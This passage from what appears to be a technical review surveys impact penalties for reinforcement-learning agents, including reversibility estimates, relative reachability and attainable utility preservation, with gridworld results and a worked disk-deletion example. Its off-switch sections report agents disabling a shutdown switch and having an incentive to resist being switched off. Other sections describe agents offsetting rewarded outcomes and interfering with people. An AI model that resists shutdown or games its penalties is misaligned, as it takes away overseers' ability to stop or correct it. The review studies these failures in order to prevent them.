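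The two quantities are linked. For an agent following a fixed policy,

estimated reversibility ≥ ½ × probability that the agent returns

An estimate of 0.05, for example, means that this agent returns at most 10% of the time. It is harder to establish whether some other agent could return. If the agent takes every available action with probability at least 0.1, the estimate must fall below 0.1³ ÷ 2 = 0.0005 to rule out a three-step undo, such as restoring the backup in the disk example. Few real logs are long enough to support an estimate that small.

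Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration subtracts a penalty when an action looks too hard to reverse, so a large enough reward can still justify it. Reversibility-aware control rejects such actions and draws again from the policy until it finds an acceptable one.

They tested both in simple environments:

- In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. An agent trained on the penalty alone, with no task reward, reached the maximum score of 200 steps.
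- In a version of Cartpole that lasted up to 50,000 steps, purely random actions filtered by reversibility-aware control kept the pole up seemingly without limit. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter had learned only from random runs that lasted 20 steps on average.
- In Turf, walking on grass spoils it, and a stone path leads to the goal. With reversibility-aware control, the agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly.
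- In Sokoban, adding the penalty to an existing algorithm improved its performance, and the agent came to solve all 1,000 test levels consistently. Some apparently final moves in this game are reversible, including one push that takes at least 17 moves to undo.

The Cartpole result is impressive, but the task favors the method because balancing a pole consists almost entirely of staying in states from which the agent can recover. Most tasks for software agents involve more than that.

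Learning from the order of events also fails to separate what an agent usually does from what it has to do. If an agent always reads a support ticket before closing it and never reopens one, closing a ticket will look irreversible, even though anyone can reopen it with a click. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training on agents whose behaviour keeps changing and is partly random. It is more dangerous to rate an irreversible action as reversible. Like the planning test, the estimate would make this mistake about publishing a salary list if the agent later took the list down.

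### Penalties compared with an actual undo

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replaced the neural network with a simple count. After each action, the agent checks whether it returns to the earlier state within K steps. It records 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and a running average of these results gives Φ(s, a), the estimated chance of returning. The agent then learns from the reward

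r − λ(1 − Φ(s, a))

The method also has a rollback step. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the simulator returns the agent to its previous state. Another rule makes the agent learn slightly more from these bad steps.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested the method in two very small environments. CliffWalking is a 4 × 12 grid with a cliff along one edge. Taxi is a 5 × 5 grid with 500 possible states, in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger and is penalized for picking up or dropping off in the wrong place. They ran each version of the agent for 100,000 episodes.

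| Agent | CliffWalking: mean return | CliffWalking: falls per episode | Taxi: mean return | Taxi: illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The rollback produced all the improvement. The reversibility penalty alone made the agent slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning in both environments, and adding it to the rollback did not help.

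Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to harmless loops and resets, which mislead the estimate. A simpler reason is probably also that Φ measures whether the agent did go back, whereas R measures whether it could. An agent making good progress has no reason to turn round, so a penalty based on Φ discourages the moves that lead to the goal. Similarly, counting how often users restore deleted files would be a poor measure of whether the files can be restored, because most people never want them back.

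In Taxi, the full method used about 111.5 rollbacks per episode, nearly the same as the number of illegal actions under ordinary Q-learning. This suggests that the agent kept making the same mistakes and the simulator kept cancelling them. The experiment is good evidence that an undo is valuable when one exists, but it does little to show that agents learn to be careful. A simulator can easily restore the previous state, but an operator has to build that ability into real software, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

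The settings did not carry over between the two grids. The best initial guess for Φ was close to 0 in CliffWalking and between 0.8 and 0.9 in Taxi. Sorstkins and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for neural networks or larger environments.

### One vase or a hundred

The unreachability penalty has the same defect seen earlier in the case of the egg and the kitchen fire, even with a perfect estimate of whether the agent can get back. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a single irreversible action raises the penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking one vase gets the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

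Suppose an agent has to break one vase to reach its goal, and could get there one second sooner by walking through 99 more. The penalty is 1 on either route, so even a tiny reward for speed makes the agent break all 100. Raising λ doesn't help because it raises both penalties equally. The disk agent has the same problem if its disk includes a temporary folder with no backup. Once the agent empties that folder, it can never restore the exact starting state, so also wiping the customer records adds nothing to the penalty.

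Krakovna and colleagues confirmed the defect using a small gridworld called Box. The penalty failed to steer the agent away from the more damaging route, whichever baseline they used.

On a real computer, almost every action would receive the maximum penalty. Logs grow and clocks advance, so the exact starting state is gone after the first step. The leftover bookkeeping table that Waghmare and Sufi found in SQLite would be penalized as heavily as a wiped disk. A designer can tell the agent to ignore such differences, but then has to decide in advance which ones matter.

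Several of the other methods also fail to distinguish small irreversible harms from large ones. Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint depends only on whether the agent gets home, and Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block out of reach. The exploration penalty from Grinsztajn and colleagues applies to each step separately, so breaking a hundred vases one at a time brings a larger penalty than breaking one, but knocking over a whole shelf of them in a single step does not. Similarly, a software agent that deletes a thousand records with one command would receive about the same penalty as if it had deleted one.

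Rahaman and colleagues' potential does better because it rises about a hundred times as much for a hundred broken vases as for one. But it can measure only the kinds of damage that appeared in its training runs.

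## Relative reachability: counting the states an action puts out of reach

The unreachability penalty depends on a single state, whereas relative reachability covers every state. It compares how easily the agent can reach each state after an action with how easily it could have from the baseline, then averages the reductions. An agent that has already emptied a temporary folder is still penalized for wiping the customer records, because doing so puts many states in which the records exist out of reach.

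Krakovna and colleagues build the measure on the reachability function from the previous section, R(x; y), which shrinks with every step from x to y. For a new state s and a baseline state b, the penalty, again weighted by λ, is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. The max counts only reductions in reachability, so making one state easier to reach does not offset making others harder to reach.

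### The disk example

Nothing in the disk example changes unless the agent acts, so the baseline is LIVE. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities and penalties are:

| From | To LIVE | To ARCHIVED | To DELETED | To WIPED | Penalty | Penalty with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| ARCHIVED | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0 |
| DELETED | 0.729 | 0.656 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.129 | 0 |
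| WIPED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

After deleting the data, the agent needs three steps to get back to LIVE and a fourth to reach ARCHIVED. The reachability of LIVE falls by 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, and that of ARCHIVED falls by 0.9 − 0.656 = 0.244. The other two states are no harder to reach than before, so the penalty is (0.271 + 0.244 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.129. The penalty for wiping the data is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 4 = 0.70.

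Without discounting, neither archiving nor deleting the data incurs a penalty, and the agent deletes the data but keeps the backup for any λ above about 0.13. Discounting penalizes delay, which gives the agent a reason to prefer archiving, but it also penalizes harmless moves. With discounting, the agent keeps the backup when λ exceeds about 0.18, archives the data only when λ is between about 5.1 and 8.6, and does nothing at higher values.

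With the simpler unreachability penalty, the agent archived over a wider range, from 1.75 to 6. Relative reachability therefore has no advantage in this tiny world, but it does when some irreversible loss is unavoidable and the agent can still choose how much else to destroy.

### How the penalty grows with the damage

Krakovna and colleagues consider a world with two vases, which has four states. Breaking one vase puts both states in which that vase is intact out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both leaves one of the four states reachable, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

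This penalty works less well when the task requires breaking more vases. A hundred vases have 2¹⁰⁰ states, and breaking k of them leaves a fraction 2⁻ᵏ within reach, so the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. That is 0.5 for one broken vase and almost exactly 1 for a hundred, a large enough difference to discourage 99 needless breakages after one necessary one. But the penalty for ten is already 0.999, so an agent whose task required breaking ten would have almost no reason to spare the other ninety.

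Counting groups of states solves this. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna pointed out that the method can measure the reachability of sets of states as well as single ones. If each vase has one set, containing every state in which that vase is intact, the penalty for breaking k of a hundred vases is k/100. A software agent would similarly need one recovery goal for each record or folder, not one for each possible state of the whole disk.

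Comparing states one at a time also detects substitutions. Suppose one vase would have broken anyway, and the agent saves it but breaks the other. The number of reachable states is the same whether or not the agent acts, but the penalty is 0.25 because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only the first vase is broken. A penalty on lost empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, would not detect this substitution.

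### Choosing the baseline

Outside the disk example, other people and programs change things while the agent works. The penalty then depends heavily on the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, which comes from Turner and colleagues, is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

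The Sushi gridworld shows the problem with using the starting state as the baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state that contains it is out of reach, and a penalty based on the starting state penalizes the agent for this loss. The agent therefore knocks the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating the sushi, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. An office agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from deleting their own drafts. Either inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

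The inaction baseline causes a different problem, which the Vase gridworld illustrates. Here the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks. After the rescue, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they are from the baseline, so a discounted penalty subtracts a little reward on every step. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. An agent rewarded once for rescuing a file from a scheduled deletion could likewise move the file to safety and then return it to the deletion queue.

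With the stepwise baseline, an intact vase becomes the default as soon as the agent has taken it off the belt. The agent receives a penalty for each action only once, on the same step as it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines with a tabular Q-learner, an agent that stores a separate value estimate for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. In the third test, Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state, because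 the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

The table shows which tests each combination failed. It covers the versions that penalize only losses and includes attainable utility, which the next section discusses.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
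| Relative reachability, discounted | Sushi | Vase | None |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Sushi | None | None |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Sushi | Vase, in some runs | None |

Undiscounted relative reachability passed the Vase test even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version does not penalize it and gives the agent no reason to offset it. Krakovna and colleagues also tried versions that penalize gains in reachability or attainable utility as well as losses, and all of these failed the Vase test with the inaction baseline.

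The pass in Sushi is an accident. The belt never runs backwards, so the agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does. The unreachability penalty is therefore constant and cannot influence the agent's choice. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artefact of the gridworld.

Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0 on Box, but 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, so Sushi and Vase mainly test whether a penalty creates a new problem.

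The experimenters also gave every penalty its most favourable weight, trying eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that did best on a performance score hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a score could train the agent on it and would not need a penalty. Without one, the usual approach is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that this can jump straight from an inactive agent to an unsafe one. That would happen in the disk example with the experimenters' values, which included 3 and 10 but nothing in between. The discounted agent does nothing at 10 and deletes at 3, so the search would miss the weights at which it archives.

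Another experiment used a gridworld where an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability penalized only losses, with or without discounting. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and can then reach very little, so staying on does not reduce its options compared with the baseline. Penalizing gains as well as losses kept the agent from disabling the switch, but this also discourages useful changes. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every version, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The program could not run the recursive stepwise version in this world.

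The off-switch result shows that an agent can preserve its own options and still take away people's ability to stop it, so that ability needs separate protection in any recoverability score.

### Delayed effects and an expiring backup

The stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the vase is still intact right after the agent places it. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step, so the program detects no loss at any step. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The program runs one rollout from the new state and another from the baseline, then compares the two futures.

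Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at one future step. Krakovna and colleagues average over all future steps, giving earlier ones more weight:

RV(s; y) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ R(sₖ; y)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s, for k ≥ 0. This γ is the rollout discount, which can differ from the discount inside R. The penalty then uses RV in place of R throughout.

Suppose the backup in the disk example expires, so that seven no-ops turn DELETED into WIPED, and any restoration begun before it expires will finish. With a rollout discount of 0.9, DELETED gets a weight of 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.522 and WIPED gets the remaining 0.478. If the agent had left the data alone, the disk would have stayed in LIVE.

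| Target state | From LIVE | From DELETED, over the rollout | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 1 | 0.522 × 0.729 = 0.380 | 0.620 |
| ARCHIVED | 0.9 | 0.522 × 0.656 = 0.342 | 0.558 |
| DELETED | 0.9 | 0.522 × 1 = 0.522 | 0.378 |
| WIPED | 0.9 | 0.522 × 0.9 + 0.478 × 1 = 0.948 | 0 |

The penalty for deleting is now (0.620 + 0.558 + 0.378 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.389, about three times the earlier 0.129. If the archive does not expire, an agent with λ = 1 now archives, because archiving is worth 0.53 and deleting 0.511. The range of λ that leads to archiving widens from 5.1–8.6 to roughly 0.94–8.6. In this example, knowing when the backup expires helps more than tuning λ carefully.

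Rollouts do not give the agent a reason to undo its earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. A software agent that pauses nightly backups to move a database would have no incentive to turn them back on.

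Some offsetting is therefore desirable. The agent should undo the steps it took only as a means, such as opening the door, but not the result the user asked for, such as the vase's rescue. Krakovna and colleagues now recommend the inaction baseline, counted from the start of the task, and rely on the task reward to protect the result. In the Vase world, this means rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, rather than once for picking it up.

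Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in those states. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious because the method is meant to keep mistakes correctable.

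The inaction baseline also becomes less relevant the longer an agent runs, because the world in which it never acted drifts further from the real one. Krakovna acknowledged this on AXRP and suggested restarting the baseline after each subtask, though she called the idea ad hoc. Naiff and Goel (2023) argue for a similar compromise in *Low-impact agency*. Undoing recent steps is often right, but reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. For an agent that handles separate requests, restarting the baseline with each request is a sensible default, provided the agent first undoes its temporary changes.

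### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a reasonable standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline assigns no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that the crash would have ruined anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but that kind of default is hard to define without knowing the task. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline can fail in the same way if the agent takes over a moving car.

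Rollouts can also exaggerate harm, because they assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. A jump would be evaluated as if the agent couldn't plan its landing, and stopping a server to upgrade it would look like leaving it off for good. Lindner and colleagues propose simulating what the agent would actually do next. This would give a fairer estimate for the upgrade, but the estimate would depend on the agent finishing the job, and a crash halfway would leave the server down.

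### Too many states, and which of them matter

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of states, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set of states instead. For a software agent, an operator could list a few dozen recovery goals, such as restoring this morning's customer table, and measure how many steps each would take.

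Neural networks can estimate reachability for pairs of states that were not in their training data, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be correct. *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a negative result for methods that learn reachability from a sample of states. These methods make the estimates consistent from one step to the next on the sampled states and rely on generalization for the rest.

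The calculation also requires predicting what would have happened without the agent. The 2018 experiments used a perfect simulator for this. Krakovna and colleagues later had the agent learn the prediction from its own no-ops, assuming that a no-op would change nothing in states where the agent had not yet tried one, and got similar results. An operator can sometimes run a second copy of a system without the agent, but cannot use the copy to find out what customers or colleagues would have done.

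Equal weights on all states produce odd results even in the disk example. Almost two-thirds of the penalty for archiving comes from the extra step the agent would now need to delete or wipe the data, which few owners would mind. If only LIVE and ARCHIVED count, the penalties are 0.05 for archiving, 0.257 for deleting and 0.95 for wiping, and the agent archives for any λ between about 1.4 and 12. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

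Permanent traces, such as log entries, cause a similar distortion. If the state records whether one such entry exists, opening a file puts half of all states out of reach, because the entry can never be removed. On AXRP, Krakovna advised describing states as coarsely as possible while keeping every distinction that people care about. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues offer a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, with more credit for closer matches, but someone still has to decide how to measure similarity.

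That decision depends on what people value. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a pool. If the owner only needs a bucketful of water, anyone can refill the bucket. If the water has a precise balance of salts for an industrial process, it is hard to restore, and if it came from a late husband's last bath, nobody can restore it. The robot can't avoid every risk of this kind, since almost any action is irreversible by some standard. Krakovna replied that weights on states can represent the water's value, and that a robot might infer some of those values from how people have arranged their surroundings. Armstrong agreed that low-impact methods need some, but not complete, knowledge of human preferences.

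Relative reachability also measures the difficulty of recovery only in steps, so a restoration that takes one step but costs $50,000 counts as easier than a free one that takes three. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for money and other resources, and a practical recoverability score would need one.

### Deriving the penalty from future tasks

Relative reachability began as an intuitive formula. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived something very close to it from their argument about later tasks. Nobody knows what those tasks will be, so the method treats each state as a possible goal and pays the agent in advance for being able to reach it:

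extra reward = λ D(s) Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

In this formula, F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps from s to the goal of task i. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. λ sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula reduces to a reward for reversibility.

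On its own, this reward causes interference. Suppose the world will change irreversibly from state A to state B unless the agent prevents it, as when a person is about to eat the sushi. The agent has an incentive to prevent the change whenever F(A) > (1 − γ)F(B). With γ = 0.99, it lets the change happen only if people are at least a hundred times as likely to want B later as A.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary reference agent that starts each future task from the inaction baseline. The real agent earns the reward for a task only once both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. If the real agent needs n steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs m, the reward is γ^max(n, m).

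In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In the disk example, doing nothing earns (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.925, and deleting earns (0.729 + 0.656 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 ≈ 0.796. The difference is 0.129, which matches the penalty calculated earlier.

The derivation also led to a precise definition of interference. An extra reward causes interference if, with the task reward set to zero, the agent can earn more than it would by following the baseline policy from the start. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method causes no interference in deterministic worlds.

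Randomness makes the problem harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent should not interfere in that 10% of cases, but it should not break the vase in the other 90% either. It cannot tell which case it is in from an average over both futures. In a simulator, the same random events can be replayed with and without the agent, but this is not possible in a real office.

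The experiments again used gridworlds. In this version of Vase, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the two Soko-coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it cannot retrieve them. The table gives the average number per episode of interferences for Sushi and of side effects for the other gridworlds.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
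|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Same, estimated by neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coin worlds are the best evidence that the method works when a task requires irreversible actions. Each coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the agent loses the reward for returning to the start, and that reward no longer gives it a reason to avoid the boxes. The future-task agent still went around them with a sample of only 10 possible future tasks, which supports using a small representative set. The experimenters also chose λ more realistically than in 2018, taking the highest value that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network.

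The neural network was the only version that could run with three coins, where it cut side effects by about two-thirds, from 3 to 1.04 per episode. However, it made mistakes even in the simplest worlds. The result is promising for a small network, but the agent is far from reliable because it needlessly traps a box in about one in five episodes.

These gridworld results date from 2018 and 2020, and later work has used the underlying idea more often than the exact method. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot planner that includes the expected effort of future tasks when it arranges blocks. In one example, a planner that planned only for the current task put a block where the next task needed a clear space and had to move it again. The anticipatory planner did slightly more work at the start to put the block out of the way. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026)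 discusses relative reachability but builds on attainable utility preservation. For language-model agents, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for unwanted changes when evaluating agents. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces real tools with a language model that imitates them, so a risky action does no damage.

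## Attainable utility preservation: protecting the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires only a set of other goals, whereas relative reachability requires an estimate for every state or at least a representative sample. The designer expresses each goal as an auxiliary reward, a reward function used only to detect lost options. The attainable utility of a goal is the highest total reward the agent could still obtain if it dropped its task to pursue that goal. AUP penalizes actions that change these totals. The method relies on the earlier argument that many goals depend on the same things.

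### The penalty, the scale and the full reward

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total that the agent can expect from auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s and then does its best for that reward. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over all the auxiliary rewards. The vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. The comparison uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so the no-op always has a penalty of zero.

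The size of the penalty depends on arbitrary units. Paying every auxiliary reward in cents instead of dollars would multiply it by a hundred. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the total attainable utility after a no-op:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

This scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward raises the scale but not the penalty, so the ratio shrinks even though the agent's options haven't changed. Turner and colleagues also offer another scale, the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem.

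In a small world, the agent can learn everything by trial and error:

1. The designer chooses the auxiliary rewards, for example by giving each state a random number between 0 and 1.
2. The agent takes an action and observes the next state s′.
3. For each auxiliary reward rᵢ, the agent moves its stored estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) part of the way towards rᵢ(s, a) + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.
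4. The agent uses these estimates to calculate the penalty, the scale and R_AUP.
5. It updates its estimate for the task in the same way, with R_AUP as the reward.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, and after training it takes the action with the highest task estimate.

Turner and colleagues proved that the estimates converge under the usual conditions for this kind of learning, including trying every action repeatedly. The method also takes much less computation than exact relative reachability. In a world with 10,000 states and five actions, relative reachability compares 100 million pairs of states, while thirty auxiliary rewards need 1.5 million stored estimates.

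### The disk example

In this example, the disk agent has two auxiliary rewards. The first is 1 on every step when the data is live, and the second is 1 on every step when the disk has free space. With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives 1 on every step forever gets a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

In LIVE, the attainable utility for live data is 10. For free space it is 9, because the agent needs one step to free the space. To simplify the arithmetic, the table compares the values of the states the actions lead to, as if the agent could continue after its one move. The exact Q-values would make the penalties slightly smaller without changing their order.

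| State | Live data | Free space | Penalty | Penalty ÷ 19 | Losses only ÷ 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARCHIVED | 9 | 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| DELETED | 7.29 | 10 | 2.71 + 1 = 3.71 | 0.195 | 0.143 |
| WIPED | 0 | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.579 | 0.526 |

With λ = 1, deleting is worth 0.9 − 0.195 = 0.705, archiving 0.495 and wiping 0.421, so the agent deletes the data and keeps the backup. It keeps the backup whenever λ exceeds about 0.26. It archives instead of deleting when λ is between about 3.3 and 5.7, and does nothing at higher values.

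The result depends on the first auxiliary reward. If free space were the only auxiliary reward, archiving, deleting and wiping would each have a penalty of 1/9, and the agent would wipe the disk at any λ low enough for it to act at all. At least one auxiliary reward has to depend on the thing that the agent might destroy, though the designer doesn't need to know the right goal.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on the penalty for reversible actions. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back, with certainty, in at most k steps each way. Then for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

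(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

This gives 1 for archiving (k = 1) and 2.71 for deleting (k = 3), matching the largest changes in the table. An irreversible action can change an attainable utility by up to 10.

A higher discount factor widens the gap. With γ = 0.99, the scaled penalties are 0.010 for archiving, 0.020 for deleting and 0.508 for wiping. In their 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues found that a low γ penalized the agent merely for moving around. The best value was about 0.996 in the gridworld where they searched for it. When γ was closer to 1, the agent needed too much experience to learn the auxiliary values.

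### Why gains count as well as losses

Counting gains adds 0.053 to the scaled penalty for each of the three actions. This is the increase in attainable free space, which is what the user asked for. Because the addition is the same for all three, it affects whether the agent acts at all but not which action it prefers. If only losses count, archiving is worthwhile up to λ ≈ 11.4, twice the limit of 5.7 when gains count too.

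Turner and colleagues accept this drawback because penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose the operator is about to halt the disk agent. If the agent does nothing, it can earn nothing once halted, so both attainable utilities fall to 0. If it blocks the halt, they stay at 10 and 9, a total gain of 19 compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, but the penalty on absolute changes is 19 before scaling, well above the 11 for wiping the disk. The penalty also discourages the agent from shutting itself down when nobody has asked, since that would change its attainable utilities too.

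AUP's protection worked in the off-switch test from Krakovna and colleagues, but not in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent merely got stuck. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's 2022 dissertation, presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to prevent it from seeking power.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the question of gains as a separate design choice. They write both relative reachability and AUP as

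d(s; b) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here b is the baseline state, x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of that value the agent can attain, and wₓ is a weight. In relative reachability, each x is a state and f counts only losses. In AUP, each x is a reward function and f is the absolute difference. A designer can use either version of f with either method. Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP in which each state has its own auxiliary reward, equal to 1 the first time the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise.

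A recoverability score should count only losses, because freeing disk space is not damage, and protect the off switch separately, as Nayebi's design does.

Nayebi also adapts AUP to agents that cannot see the whole state. The agent calculates the expected value of each auxiliary reward from its own beliefs, and the penalty is the average change in these values. For example, suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for having a backup. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a backup exists, and its action would lower this to 40%, the expected value changes by 0.5. This is closer to the situation of a tool-using agent, which knows about the disk only from what its tools return. But if the agent wrongly believes that a second copy exists, deleting the only real one will look harmless.

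### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues built or borrowed five small worlds, each designed to expose one kind of mistake:

- **Options:** as in the Box gridworld, the shortest route traps a crate in a corner.
- **Damage:** a person paces across the route, and the agent can bump into them.
- **Correction:** an off switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- **Offset:** as in the Vase gridworld, the agent can rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt.
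- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it for no good reason.

The agents earned 1 for completing the task. A score hidden from them subtracted 2 for the side effect. The auxiliary set contained 30 random reward functions, and λ was 0.67. Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time to see which mattered.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
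|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a simulator | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

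AUP passed all five tests and relative reachability passed three, but this doesn't show that measuring effects on goals is better than measuring effects on states. The version of relative reachability in the table used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. AUP failed Offset when it used that baseline and Correction when it counted only losses, the same two tests that relative reachability failed. Turner and colleagues attributed much of AUP's advantage to its design choices, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. Krakovna and colleagues' results fit this, since both measures passed all three of their main tests with the stepwise baseline.

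The version that learned without a simulator failed Correction because shutdown is delayed. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the off-switch on the second, so disabling it at once barely changes what the agent can attain. Turner and colleagues work through a case with one auxiliary reward, which is 1 for every step the agent stays on. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing staying on with being shut down would give 1 / (1 − γ), or 250 with γ = 0.996.

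The version that passed used a perfect model of the world to compare inaction rollouts up to step nine. A software agent that cancels tonight's backup needs rollouts too, because a one-step comparison would miss the effect of cancelling while the agent could still reinstate the backup on its next step.

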